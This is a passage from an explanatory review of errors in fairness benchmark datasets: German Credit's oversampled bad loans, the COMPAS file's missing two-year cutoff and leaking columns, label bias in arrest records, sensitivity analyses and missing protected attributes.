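Errors in the column descriptions can also mislead people. In *Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments*, Luo, Ghanta and colleagues (2026) gave 18 people without AI training a plain-language description of every column and asked them to devise their own fairness criteria for a credit model. One criterion concerned foreign workers who had been late with payments in the past. If the descriptions followed the Statlog table, this criterion actually selected mostly Germans who were repaying their current loans on time.

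### What the sampling does to error rates

German Credit contains a much larger share of bad loans than the bank actually had. *The explanation dialogues* (2025), citing Grömping, gives the original share as 5%. The sample was drawn with 30% so that there would be enough bad loans to study. A 30% rate doesn't look suspicious by itself, since the lending datasets in *findr* have default rates from 4% to 40%.

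Oversampling doesn't bias the true positive rate or the false positive rate, provided the sampling was random among good loans and among bad ones. Each rate looks at people with one label only, so the equal opportunity gap and the equalized odds difference carry over as well. Measures that combine people with different labels do not. Take an invented model that approves 90% of good borrowers and refuses half of the bad ones:

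| | In the file (30% bad) | At the bank (5% bad) |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the model | 78% | 88% |
| Accuracy of approving everyone | 70% | 95% |
| Share of refused borrowers whose loans were bad | 68% | 21% |
| Gap in bad loans between borrowers aged 25 or under and older ones | 14.9 points | 3.8 points |

The model does better than the constant prediction in the file but worse at the bank. The last row doesn't depend on the model, because it is calculated from the real ages in the file, reweighted to a 5% share of bad loans. It equals the demographic parity gap of a model that predicts every label correctly. A paper that uses the file to measure how much accuracy a bank would lose by closing that gap therefore starts from a gap about four times too large.

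The Statlog documentation sets the cost of lending to a bad borrower at five times the cost of refusing a good one. Because 300 of the 1,000 borrowers in the file are bad, refusing everyone costs 700 and approving everyone costs 1,500. If only 5% were bad, refusing everyone would cost 950 and approving everyone 250.

The sample also includes only people to whom the bank lent money, though papers often call them applicants. A clerk had already turned away the applicants who seemed too risky, and nobody knows whether they would have repaid, which is an example of selective labels. Fabris and colleagues point out that this matters less for a model meant to run after a clerk's first screening.

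The lack of refused applications in the file matters a great deal for claims about discrimination, because researchers can't compare refusals across groups. The few foreign workers in the data may have repaid well because the bank accepted only the most reliable ones, or by chance. The high share of bad loans among property owners might likewise mean that clerks accepted weaker applicants if they owned a house. Researchers can't confirm either explanation from this data.

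### What the corrected release can and cannot fix

South German Credit appeared in the UCI archive in November 2019 with the same 1,000 loans, a new code table and a script for reading the file. A second version followed in 2020, and *South German Credit Data*, the documentation for a teaching package in R, refers users to it. The corrected release can be used to explain a model's decisions, which the old code table made impossible.

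A correction can't restore information that the file never contained. Sex still can't be recovered. The loan amounts were transformed in a way that kept their order, and no record of the formula survives. The transformation is harmless when *Fair Bubble Sort* ranks borrowers by loan amount, but sums and averages in marks mean little. The exact figures behind the ranges are also missing, and "no savings account" shares a code with "unknown". The sample still has too many bad loans, no refused applicants and only 1,000 rows.

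The UCI Machine Learning Repository still offers the Statlog release as well, so researchers looking for German Credit can easily get the wrong table. *Representation Fidelity* (2026), which studies whether the data held about people matches how they describe themselves, chose German Credit partly because its features have "a clear encoding", but that description fits only the corrected release.

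## What errors does the COMPAS data file contain?

The German Credit errors were mostly in the documentation, but the worst error in COMPAS is that ProPublica, which built the file in 2016, included 998 defendants it should have left out. All of them had been rearrested. Matias Barenstein, an economist at the US Federal Trade Commission, reported the mistake in 2019 in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*. Several of the smaller errors arise because ProPublica made the file to audit one score, not to train new models.

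### How ProPublica built the file

According to *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, ProPublica chose Broward County because it is large and used the score in pretrial release decisions, and because Florida has strong open-records laws. ProPublica requested records from the sheriff's office and received scores from 2013 and 2014 for 18,610 people. It discarded scores from parole, probation and other stages, which left 11,757 people scored before trial. The scores run from 1 to 10, and Northpointe, the vendor, labels 1 to 4 low, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high.

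To find out whether these people reoffended, the reporters downloaded about 80,000 criminal records, up to 1 April 2016, from the county clerk's website. They matched the records to the scores by first name, last name and date of birth, and added jail and prison records. They then linked each score to a case with an arrest or charge within 30 days of the screening, when the defendant answered the COMPAS questionnaire. They counted anyone who went to jail for a new offence after that case as a recidivist, but excluded traffic tickets and arrests for missing a court date. For most of the analysis ProPublica used a two-year window, because Northpointe's guide says the score predicts a new offence within two years.

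ProPublica calculated its error rates on 7,214 people. For some other analyses, it needed details of the original charge, which it had for 6,172 people, 5,278 of whom were Black or white. Fairness papers still report these three row counts.

ProPublica's audit counted a medium or high score as a prediction of recidivism. Among people with no new arrest within two years, 45% of Black defendants had a medium or high score, compared with 23% of white defendants. Among recidivists, 48% of white defendants had a low score, compared with 28% of Black defendants. In its *Response to ProPublica*, Northpointe, now called equivant, "unequivocally rejects" the charge of racial bias. The company based its argument on positive predictive value, which ProPublica itself had put at 63% for Black defendants and 59% for white defendants.

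ProPublica published the data so that others could check its work. An audit requires a score, an outcome and a race for each person. Training a model also requires reliable inputs and a label that means the same thing in every row, but few researchers checked whether the file had them.

### The missing cutoff

Establishing that someone went two years without a new arrest requires two years of records. ProPublica's records ended on 1 April 2016, so its two-year file should contain nobody screened after 1 April 2014. ProPublica applied this cutoff to non-recidivists but included recidivists screened through the end of 2014.

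The rule was to keep a person if the records covered two years or if the person had a new arrest within two years. As a result, everyone in the file who was screened in October 2014 is a recidivist. A defendant screened that month and arrested again in January 2015 is included because the outcome is already known. But a defendant screened that month who had no new arrest by April 2016, when the records end, is left out because the two-year period still had six months to go.

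Barenstein found the problem by plotting the number of people in the file screened each week. Before the two-year selection, ProPublica's data contained 10,331 people, of whom 3,473 were recidivists. The selection removed 3,115 non-recidivists but only two recidivists, both because they had no score category. Of the 7,214 people left, 998 were screened after the cutoff.

Removing those 998 people reduces the number with a new arrest within two years from 3,251 to 2,253, so ProPublica had kept 44% too many (40% if later arrests also count). The base rate falls from 45.1% to 36.2%.

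Two checks support the correction. Barenstein tried an earlier cutoff, in January 2014, because time in prison shortens the period in which a person can reoffend. This gave a two-year reoffending rate of 36.3%. The second check was survival analysis, which can include people with incomplete records by following each person for as long as the records last. It gives a two-year rate of 34% for all 10,331 people, 37% for the corrected file and 46% for ProPublica's version.

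Northpointe, ProPublica's opponent in the dispute, searched the data for mistakes in 2016 but also missed the error involving the 998. ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* concedes one mistake that Northpointe did find, overlapping time intervals for four of 10,985 defendants.

### Which results change

As with the oversampled bad loans in German Credit, the true and false positive rates hardly suffer. The correction removes no non-recidivists, so the false positive rate stays exactly the same. The true positive rate could have changed, but 62% of the extra recidivists had a medium or high score, almost the same as the 63% among the others. Positive predictive value does change, because it depends on the base rate $p$:

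$$\text{PPV} = \frac{\text{TPR} \cdot p}{\text{TPR} \cdot p + \text{FPR} \cdot (1-p)}$$

With a true positive rate of 0.626 and a false positive rate of 0.323, this gives

$$\frac{0.626 \times 0.451}{0.626 \times 0.451 + 0.323 \times 0.549} = 0.61 \quad \text{and} \quad \frac{0.626 \times 0.362}{0.626 \times 0.362 + 0.323 \times 0.638} = 0.52$$

The table follows from Barenstein's counts. The last row is a constant prediction that nobody will have a new arrest.

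| | ProPublica's file | With the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| People | 7,214 | 6,216 |
| Base rate | 45.1% | 36.2% |
| False positive rate | 32.3% | 32.3% |
| True positive rate | 62.6% | 62.7% |
| Positive predictive value | 61% | 52% |
| Accuracy of the COMPAS score | 65.4% | 65.8% |
| Accuracy of the constant prediction | 54.9% | 63.8% |

Applying the cutoff hardly changes the score's accuracy, as Barenstein notes, but it makes the constant prediction that no one reoffends much more accurate. The score is more accurate than that prediction by about 10 percentage points in ProPublica's file and by only 2 with the cutoff, so most of its apparent advantage came from the extra recidivists.

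With the cutoff applied, ProPublica's main finding still holds, since the false positive rates remain 45% for Black defendants and 23% for white defendants, and the true positive rates barely change. Northpointe's defence is slightly weaker. Positive predictive value, the share of defendants with a medium or high score who were arrested again, falls from 63% to 55% for Black defendants and from 59% to 49% for white defendants, which widens the difference from about 4 points to about 6.

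These results concern a fixed score that Northpointe had calculated before ProPublica collected its data. Fairness papers train new models on the file, and a model trained on too many recidivists will predict recidivism too often. The extra recidivists multiply the odds of recidivism by about 1.44 (3,251 divided by 2,253). If they otherwise resemble the other recidivists, a model that is well calibrated on the file will estimate a 50% chance for someone whose real chance is about 41%. A model that predicts a new arrest whenever its estimate exceeds 50% will therefore have higher true and false positive rates than one trained on corrected data. So the measures that Barenstein found to be stable can also change when a model is trained on the file.

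The difference in base rates by race makes this problem worse. In ProPublica's file, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants are recidivists, so the most accurate constant prediction is a new arrest for Black defendants and no new arrest for white defendants. With the cutoff applied, the rates fall to 43% and 30%, and the most accurate constant prediction is no new arrest for either group. A weak model that relies heavily on race could therefore show a very large demographic parity gap on ProPublica's file and a much smaller one on the corrected data. Barenstein did not train any models, and so did not estimate how much published comparisons between fairness interventions would change.

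The usual filtering doesn't correct the missing cutoff. In the filtered sample of 6,172 people, 2,809 (45.5%) are recidivists. The companion file on violent recidivism has the same error, and the smaller version that ProPublica published also leaves out everyone whose new offence was non-violent, although these people should be included as negatives.

### Columns that give away the answer

Because the cutoff is missing, the screening date also predicts recidivism in the file. Between 35% and 38% of the people screened in the quarters before April 2014 are recidivists, whereas everyone screened after the cutoff date is. A model given this column can correctly classify 998 people, or 14% of the file, from the date alone. Other columns with dates from around the time of the screening could leak the same information. Fabris and colleagues list this leak, together with redundant columns, among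 the reasons why ProPublica's cleaning steps are not enough.

One of the redundant columns nearly duplicates the label. The label records whether a person was arrested again within two years, and the other column records whether they were arrested again at any time before the records end. The two differ for only 220 people, so a model that predicts the label from the other column will be right 97% of the time. Researchers who pick a few inputs by hand will avoid this problem, but those who use every column may not.

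The age column is wrong because ProPublica calculated age as of April 2016, when it collected the data, instead of at the screening. According to Barenstein, this overstates some people's ages by up to two years. The error must sometimes be larger, because more than three years passed between a screening in January 2013 and April 2016. Every screening took place at least 15 months before April 2016, so a group recorded as "under 25" contains nobody who was 24 when screened. This matters because age is one of the strongest predictors of a new arrest, and some papers use it as a protected attribute.

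### Mismatched and missing records

Matching by name and date of birth fails when a clerk mistypes either. ProPublica checked a random sample of 400 cases and found the wrong criminal record attached to 3.75% of them, give or take 1.8 points. That would be about 270 of the 7,214 people in the file, with a range of roughly 140 to 400. A mismatch can give someone another person's past offences or hide a new arrest. The error rate is modest for administrative data, and it would distort a fairness result mainly if mismatches were more common in one racial group. ProPublica doesn't break the figure down by race.

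Barenstein lists further gaps without trying to repair them:

- ProPublica dropped the last 756 people on its list for no stated reason, although many of them had the required two years of records.
- It found no usable case information for 719 people, some of whom are among those 756.
- At least 688 people had several screening dates, and ProPublica somehow chose one for each.
- Very few screenings date from June and July 2013, a gap that was already present in the county's data.
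- A person who moved away or died may look like someone who stayed out of trouble.

None of these affects the base rate as much as the missing cutoff does.

ProPublica published its raw data and its analysis code, but not the code that turned the raw data into the table it analyzed. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020) therefore rebuilt the table from the raw data in *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*. They required two years of records for everyone, which avoids the cutoff error, and calculated each person's age at the screening date. They also found signs of missing records. Some people had no charge recorded near their screening date, and others were recorded as starting probation twice without finishing it in between.

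Rudin and colleagues also found people whose scores did not fit their records. One person with 22 arrests and 40 charges, including armed robbery, had the lowest possible score for violent recidivism. The researchers think that someone entered wrong information or left some out when calculating such scores. Other people had high scores but little or no criminal history. The file may lack their old offences, or their scores may reflect questionnaire answers that the file doesn't contain.

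Fabris and colleagues put the share of missing values in the COMPAS file at 80%, compared with 7% for Adult. Many of the blanks are probably harmless, since the columns describing a new arrest are empty for anyone who wasn't rearrested. But researchers have to decide which blanks mean "none" and which mean "unknown", and there is no standard procedure for doing so.

### No clear record of detention

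The file doesn't clearly show whether a defendant went home or stayed in jail before trial. This matters because a defendant in jail has far less opportunity to commit a new offence. Fabris and colleagues point out that anyone studying what would have happened under a different decision has to guess from other columns whether the defendant was detained. ProPublica kept non-recidivists only if it had observed them for two years, excluding time in jail and prison, but it kept recidivists however long it had observed them. For 63 of the 11,757 people, the dates imply negative time outside prison. The effect of custody on the recidivism label seems small. Barenstein estimates that under 2% of recidivists committed the new offence in custody, and that removing them would lower the base rate by less than a percentage point.

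The two-year window is also a poor fit for decisions about release before trial. A judge making that decision needs to know the risk until the case ends, which may take only months, but Bao and colleagues note that the window includes arrests after the case had closed. The county calculated a separate score for the risk of missing a court date, but ProPublica did not analyse it.

### What the file lacks for studying the original score

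Northpointe calculates the score from a questionnaire, and most of the answers are not in the file. Rudin and colleagues used the vendor's documentation to work out that the general recidivism score depends on age and the answers to 26 questions. Even after adding probation records, they could reconstruct the answers to only four, all about criminal history. They had none of the answers to the 12 questions on education and work or the 10 on drugs and alcohol. According to equivant's *Official Response to Science Advances*, most of the 137 questions that critics often count as COMPAS inputs play no part in the risk score.

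These gaps matter little for training a new model to predict arrests, but they matter a lot for explaining why Northpointe's score differs by race. ProPublica had also reported that Black defendants were 45% more likely to get a medium or high score than white defendants with similar records, age and sex. Its calculation used three age bands (under 25, 25 to 45, and over 45), but Rudin and colleagues found that the score falls steadily with age, and fastest among the young. The median age was 27 for Black defendants and 33 for white ones, so an age difference within a band could look like an effect of race. After they removed their estimate of the age effect, adding race to the remaining information reduced the prediction error by only 2% to 3%. They conclude that the score needn't depend on race except through age and criminal history, though only the vendor could confirm this.

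The age difference also explains part of the gap in error rates. Rudin and colleagues tested a rule that predicts a new arrest for everyone aged 24 or under. Its false positive rate was about 10 percentage points higher for Black defendants, roughly half the gap that ProPublica found for COMPAS. A researcher who doesn't account for age can't tell how much of the gap it explains, though this doesn't make the gap an error in the data.

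### Race categories and real names

The file gives each defendant's race as the sheriff's office recorded it: Black, white, Hispanic, Asian, Native American or Other. Bao and colleagues object that these categories omit Native Hawaiians and Pacific Islanders and treat Hispanic as a race, whereas official American statistics treat it as an ethnicity that people of any race can have. A Black Hispanic defendant could be recorded as either Black or Hispanic, depending on who filled in the form. Many papers keep only the Black and white defendants, so this problem remains in their comparisons but is hidden.

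Fabris and colleagues warn that the file also contains obvious identifiers alongside race and criminal history. The underlying records were already public in Florida, and ProPublica needed the names to match those records. Researchers testing a fairness intervention don't need the names, but every copy of the original file still links real people to arrests from 2013 or 2014. Rudin and colleagues changed the names when they printed individual cases.

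## What happens when the recorded outcome is not the true one?

Even without the mistakes described so far, COMPAS would record arrests, while a judge deciding on release wants to know about crimes. Arrest records miss people who commit offences without getting caught and include people who committed none. The effect on a fairness result depends largely on whether these errors are equally common in every group.

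### Noise, bias and missing outcomes

Random label noise is error that affects every group at the same rate, such as clerks mistyping one record in fifty. Label bias is error that differs systematically between groups. Arrest records contain label bias if police catch most offenders in one neighbourhood but only half in another. Adult would contain it too if women under-reported their income more than men.

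Selective labels, as in German Credit, are a different problem because the outcome is missing instead of wrong. For example, nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released. The two problems combine when a dataset lists a detained defendant as "not rearrested", because this replaces the missing outcome with a wrong one.

### Rearrest and missed court dates

Bao and colleagues first object to what pretrial datasets measure. Under American law, flight and violent crime are among the only dangers that justify holding someone before trial. The datasets instead use rearrest, often for any offence, as a proxy for violent crime, and failure to appear in court as a proxy for flight. Failure to appear covers every missed hearing. Surveys find that people miss court because of work, transport or scheduling problems, but the label doesn't distinguish them from people who fled.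 A model that predicts this label well could recommend jail for people who needed a text-message reminder or childcare at the courthouse.

Their second objection is that the errors vary with race and class. Poorer people have less control over their working hours and transport, and police patrol some neighbourhoods more heavily than others. The evidence is strongest for drugs. *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova, 2020) cites surveys in which white Americans are at least as likely as Black Americans to use or sell drugs, although Black Americans are more than twice as likely to be arrested for it.

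Most of these models also use past arrests as inputs, so bias in arrests affects both the inputs and the recorded outcome. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2023), in *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink*, show that adding inputs can then make a model worse. Suppose two people have identical criminal records, but one lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood and the other in a lightly policed one. The first is more likely to be arrested again. The second probably committed more offences to get the same record, and may well be more likely to offend again. If so, a model trained on arrests that includes neighbourhood as an input will rate the wrong person as riskier, even as its measured accuracy improves. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues advise dropping an input if, given the other inputs, it is correlated with the recorded outcome and the true one in opposite directions.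 Checking this directly requires the true outcome, so in practice researchers have to argue for it from what they know about policing.

### Who gets arrested for violent crime

A common response is to predict only arrests for violent offences, where police have less discretion. The racial make-up of the attackers victims report also roughly matches that of the people arrested. However, this leaves fewer positive labels. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026), a law article, describes this as a choice between scarce but meaningful data and plentiful but less meaningful data.

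Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues (2021), in *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense*, tested whether this trust in arrests for violent offences is justified. They used incident reports that police in 16 states sent to the FBI between 2007 and 2016, and kept the roughly 3.5 million incidents with one victim and one offender, each recorded as Black or white. For each type of offence, they calculated how often the offender was arrested.

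| Offence | Incidents | White offenders arrested | Black offenders arrested | Average gap within a state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Murder | 9,181 | 73% | 67% | 2 points |
| Rape | 103,309 | 27% | 25% | 2 points |
| Robbery | 101,133 | 36% | 19% | 11 points |
| Aggravated assault | 596,324 | 62% | 44% | 6 points |
| Simple assault | 2,669,399 | 57% | 43% | 6 points |

Police were more likely to arrest white offenders than Black offenders for robbery and assault, while the difference for murder and rape was small. This weakens the claim that arrest data exaggerate violent offending by Black people.

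Much of the difference comes from geography. In Memphis, 26% of simple assaults led to an arrest, compared with 54% in Nashville, and within each city the rates for Black and white offenders were similar. But Memphis accounted for 51% of Tennessee's simple assaults by Black offenders and 5% of those by white offenders, so the statewide gap in arrest rates was 20 percentage points. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that police may put less effort into crimes with Black victims, or that residents who distrust the police may cooperate less, but the data can't be used to tell which explanation is right.

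Fogliato and colleagues also ran regressions that adjusted for the circumstances of each crime. The odds of arrest were then only 3% to 4% higher for white offenders in assaults, but still about 27% higher in robberies. These estimates changed in size, and sometimes in direction, with the sample of crimes, so the researchers don't treat them as the effect of race.

The study covers only crimes the police knew about, and in 2019 victims reported only about two in five violent incidents. Florida is not among the 16 states. The study therefore can't establish how biased the COMPAS label is. That label counts arrests for both drugs and assault. The available evidence suggests that drug arrests and assault arrests err in opposite directions, and nobody knows which error is larger in Broward County.

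### How unequal arrest rates distort the measurement

Suppose two hypothetical groups of 1,000 people each include 300 true offenders. A model flags 70% of the offenders and 20% of everyone else in both groups, so it treats them identically. Police arrest 80% of the offenders in group A and 50% in group B, whether or not the model flagged them. A researcher who has only the arrest records counts every offender who was not arrested as innocent.

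| | Group A | Group B | Truth in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offenders arrested | 240 | 150 | |
| People with no arrest | 760 | 850 | |
| Flagged people with no arrest | 140 + 42 = 182 | 140 + 105 = 245 | |
| False positive rate | 23.9% | 28.8% | 20% |
| True positive rate | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Positive predictive value | 48% | 30% | 60% |

The model appears to have a gap of 5 points in false positive rates and 18 points in positive predictive value, and neither exists. In general, if $p$ is the true base rate and $r$ the share of offenders arrested, then

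$$\text{measured FPR} = \frac{(1-p)\,\text{FPR} + p(1-r)\,\text{TPR}}{1 - pr}$$

The second term in the numerator is the number of uncaught offenders whom the model correctly flagged. They count as false positives, and there are more of them in the group where police catch fewer offenders.

A real gap can disappear in the same way. Suppose the model wrongly flags only 14% of the non-offenders in group B, and everything else stays the same. Of the 850 people in that group with no arrest, it then flags 98 non-offenders and 105 uncaught offenders, or 23.9%. The measured rates for the two groups are equal, although a non-offender in group A is much more likely to be flagged.

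The measured true positive rate was correct only because arrest didn't depend on the flag. In reality both may depend on the same things, such as where a person lives. If police in group B arrest 126 of the 210 flagged offenders and 24 of the 90 unflagged ones, they still arrest half of all offenders, but the measured true positive rate rises to 84%.

Random errors in the recorded outcome can also create gaps between groups. If police catch half the offenders in every group, but a third group has 500 offenders instead of 300, its measured false positive rate is 36.7%, against 28.8% in group B. The model and the arrest rate are the same for both groups, so the gap comes entirely from their different base rates. Base rates differ between groups in most fairness datasets, so the same problem can arise there.

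### Enforcing equality on the wrong labels

Suppose a researcher enforces equalized odds in the first example. The true positive rates already match, so only the measured false positive rates, 23.9% and 28.8%, need to be equalized. One simple way is to worsen the predictions for group A at random, clearing about 3% of the flagged people and flagging about 7% of the rest. Both measured rates then match across the groups, and a paper could report a gap of zero. But the changed predictions flag 37 more innocent people in group A, raising its actual false positive rate from 20% to 25% and creating a gap between the groups' actual rates.

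Wang, Liu and Levy (2020), in *Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise*, produced a similar failure with Adult. They flipped 30% of the women's labels at random, left the men's unchanged, and trained two classifiers, an ordinary one and one required to have equal true positive rates for men and women. Their figures only make sense if low income is the positive label. Measured against the correct labels, the constrained classifier had a smaller gap in true positive rates (1.8 points rather than 4.7), but it classified 84% of high-earning men as low earners, compared with 47% for the ordinary classifier. Its accuracy for men was 73.0% rather than 80.4%, barely better than predicting a low income for every man.

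Wang and colleagues also derive a formula for the damage. If $e$ is the share of true positives recorded as negative, a model that satisfies equalized odds on the recorded labels has a true gap of

$$|\text{TPR}_A - \text{TPR}_B| = |\widetilde{\text{TPR}} - \widetilde{\text{FPR}}| \cdot |e_A - e_B|$$

where the tilde marks rates measured on the recorded labels. The proof assumes that once the recorded label is known, the prediction contains no further information about the true one. Useful models usually break this assumption, because they can pick out some of the offenders whom the police missed. In the example above, the formula gives a 12-point gap in true positive rates and none in false positive rates, whereas the real gaps are zero and 5 points. Its general warning holds, but the size of the damage depends on who escapes detection.

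The dataset matters too. In *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) changed some of the disadvantaged group's positive training labels to negative, then tested the models on the original labels. The table gives the equal opportunity gap for logistic regression, averaged over ten runs.

| | No labels flipped | 20% flipped | 80% flipped | All flipped |
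|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, sex | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| COMPAS, race | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| German Credit, age | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.25 |

Label bias had a large effect on Adult and no statistically significant effect on COMPAS. Ceccon and colleagues attribute the difference to how well the other columns predict the protected attribute. In Adult they predict sex very well, so a model can learn to mark down women in particular. The COMPAS columns predict race less well, and the flipped labels lower the true positive rate for both groups. Coping with added label bias is therefore an easier test on COMPAS than on Adult. The experiment uses the datasets' own labels as the correct ones, so it measures the effect of bias added to any they already contained.

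Researchers who start with clean labels and corrupt them on purpose can see how the measured gap between groups diverges from the true gap. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) did this with models that outline regions of an image. On CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, raising corruption from 50% to 75% reduced the measured gap from 11.4 to 10.0 points, but the true gap grew from 5.5 to 17.0 points.

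### How wrong would the labels have to be?

Researchers who can't observe the true outcomes can still calculate how much label error would overturn a result. Fogliato and colleagues (2020) applied this method, called sensitivity analysis, to the COMPAS score. Their main quantity, $\alpha$, is the share of white defendants who reoffended without being arrested, the "hidden recidivists". The simplest version assumes that there are no false arrests and that police catch every Black defendant who reoffends, though the method also works without the second assumption.

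The true false positive rate for white defendants then depends on how many hidden recidivists had a medium or high score. The extremes are all of them and none of them. If $n$ is the share of white defendants with no recorded arrest, and $h$ the share with no arrest but a medium or high score, then

$$\frac{h-\alpha}{n-\alpha} \le \text{true FPR} \le \frac{h}{n-\alpha}$$

With $\alpha = 0.12$, white and Black defendants would reoffend at the same rate. The ranges below come from putting ProPublica's counts into the bounds for that case. (The counts include the recidivists whom ProPublica should have left out.)

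| | White, measured | White, possible true values | Black, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 23% | 5% to 29% | 45% |
| True positive rate | 52% | 40% to 63% | 72% |
| Positive predictive value | 59% | 59% to 94% | 63% |

ProPublica's finding holds under this test. The gap in error rates, which people often attribute to different reoffending rates, remains when those rates are equal, no matter which defendants are the hidden recidivists. Fogliato and colleagues find that for most ways of distributing the hidden recidivists among defendants, the disparities are larger than the measured ones.

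Northpointe's defence is more fragile. It depends on a given score meaning the same risk for both races, and the data pass a standard statistical test of this. But 20 hidden recidivists among more than 2,000 white defendants would be enough to make the data fail the test if all 20 had a score of 8. If no more than a tenth of the reoffenders at any score level can be hidden, it would take 30. Another common measure is the chance that a random recidivist has a higher score than a random non-recidivist. In the data it is 0.69 for white defendants, but with $\alpha = 0.12$ the true value could be anywhere from 0.51, about as good as a coin toss, to 0.84.

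Label bias can also make a risk score appear to have a fault it doesn't have. Fogliato and colleagues built a score from Pennsylvania sentencing data that seemed to overestimate the risk for white offenders. The overestimate would disappear if 1,001 of the 31,607 white offenders had reoffended without being caught, which would mean that police missed 6.9% of the white offenders who reoffended.

The obvious weakness is that nobody knows $\alpha$. *Systematic analysis of the impact of label noise correction on ML Fairness* (2023) criticizes the approach for relying on assumed amounts of noise and a small set of benchmarks. The assumption about Black defendants also matters, particularly since Black offenders were arrested less often for assault and robbery in the FBI data. If both groups have hidden recidivists, the gap in false positive rates computed from ProPublica's counts could vanish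 once hidden recidivists make up about 11% of each group. Police would then have missed about a fifth of all reoffenders, which is plausible.

But this would also require every hidden Black recidivist to have a medium or high score and every hidden white one to have a low score. If the hidden recidivists had the same mix of scores as the arrested ones of their own race, the gap would be 20 points instead of 21. ProPublica's finding therefore looks fairly safe, but this relies on a judgement about who escapes arrest that can't be confirmed from the dataset. Outside evidence, such as surveys that ask people about crimes they weren't caught for, could narrow the range, but Fogliato and colleagues (2021) point out that most of these surveys cover young people in a few places.

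*The Fragility of Fairness* (2024) extends sensitivity analysis to other kinds of data bias, including the way people are selected into a dataset.

### Bounds for missing outcomes

Bounds also work for selective labels, and the simplest bounds require no assumptions. Suppose a court releases 900 of 1,000 defendants in one group and 700 of 1,000 in another, and a quarter of those released in each group are rearrested, so the groups look the same. If the court had released everyone, the rearrest rate could have been anywhere from 22.5% to 32.5% in the first group and from 17.5% to 47.5% in the second, so either group could have the higher rate.

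*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) applies this reasoning to the trade-off between accuracy and fairness. The missing outcomes affect both a model's results and the best results any model could achieve. The paper considers every possible set of values for the missing outcomes and uses the same set for the model and the best alternative, because combining an optimistic guess for one with a pessimistic guess for the other would make the comparison meaningless.

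Measuring the gap only among the people who were released or approved can mislead. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) explains why, and studies filling in the missing outcomes with a second model's predictions instead. That model has to learn from the accepted people, so it may be wrong about the people whose outcomes are missing. The paper leaves out demographic parity because researchers can calculate it without any outcomes. For the same reason, label bias doesn't affect demographic parity. In the first worked example, the model flags 350 people in each group, and errors in the arrest records can't change that count. But demographic parity doesn't measure whether the model flagged the right people.

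### Evaluating with a second label

The most direct remedy is a dataset with two labels for each person, one biased and one closer to the truth. In *ABCFair*, Defrance, Buyl and De Bie (2024) used one about school performance. The biased label is people's guesses about how each student would do, and the better label is how the student actually did. They trained models on the guesses and evaluated them on the actual results, so a fairness intervention didn't lose accuracy merely by departing from the biased labels. They think some bias probably remains in the actual results too. The dataset has only 856 students, and such datasets are rare.

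Errors in the labels complicate the common claim that making a model fairer makes it less accurate. If the labels understate one group's achievements, a model that corrects for this will disagree with the labels more often, and its measured accuracy will fall even as its predictions improve. *Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing* (2025) argues that fairness and accuracy can support each other when researchers measure both on unbiased data. No such data exist for COMPAS, so if an intervention lowers measured accuracy, it could have made the model worse or corrected for some of the bias in the arrests.

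Coston (2026), in *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms*, proposes a check that doesn't need the true outcome. For example, a model meant to predict success at university should predict grades better than it predicts the applicant's race. The test compares the model's errors on the two, after adjusting its scores separately for each so that different base rates don't distort the comparison. In an admissions example, the model passed for gender but not for race. Failing is inconclusive because the test is designed to avoid passing bad models and may fail good ones. Passing is also limited evidence, because the researcher has to decide beforehand which recorded outcomes are acceptable stand-ins for the true one, and that is disputed for COMPAS. A model could predict rearrest much better than it predicts race and still be a poor guide to who commits crimes.

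## Which people and protected attributes are missing?

If a dataset has no column for religion, researchers can't use it to measure a gap between religious groups. In *Lazy Data Practices Harm Fairness Research*, Simson and colleagues examined which protected attributes 36 tabular datasets contain and which ones researchers use. They read 142 papers published between 2014 and June 2021. Many used several datasets, so the study covers 280 experiments, each pairing one paper with one dataset.

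### What the law protects and what the data contain

Simson and colleagues took their list of protected attributes from eight legal sources rather than from fairness papers, which would have yielded only the attributes researchers already study. The sources were the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, regional human rights documents for Africa, the Arab states, Southeast Asia, the Americas and the EU, and the rules on fair lending in the US and fair hiring in the EU. They included every attribute that a source explicitly names as a forbidden ground for discrimination, and sorted them into seven categories: gender and sexual identity, racial and ethnic origin, socioeconomic status, religion and opinion, family, disability and health, and age. They don't claim that the list is complete, and it leaves out veteran status, for example, which some countries protect.

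All eight sources list sex or gender, race, and religion. Five list disability, and only four list age. But Li and colleagues describe sex, race and age as the three attributes that fairness researchers study most. None of the 36 datasets records religion, belief or political opinion, and three record a disability or health condition. Simson and colleagues could identify or guess the protected attributes in 233 experiments, none of which used disability or health.

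Researchers also ignore protected attributes that the data do contain. Socioeconomic status is fairly common in the datasets, but researchers rarely treat it as a protected attribute. In Adult, income is the label, and in credit datasets wealth is usually an ordinary input. Simson and colleagues suggest that people tend to see wealth as a result of merit, so a gap between rich and poor looks less like discrimination. Adult also records marital status and native country. American fair lending law protects marital status and national origin, but most papers on Adult measure gaps only by sex or race.

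Simson and colleagues checked whether habits had changed by looking at papers with "fair" in the title from two 2023 conferences. They found isolated experiments on sexual orientation, property and disability, but still none on religion.

### How far privacy law and consent explain the gaps

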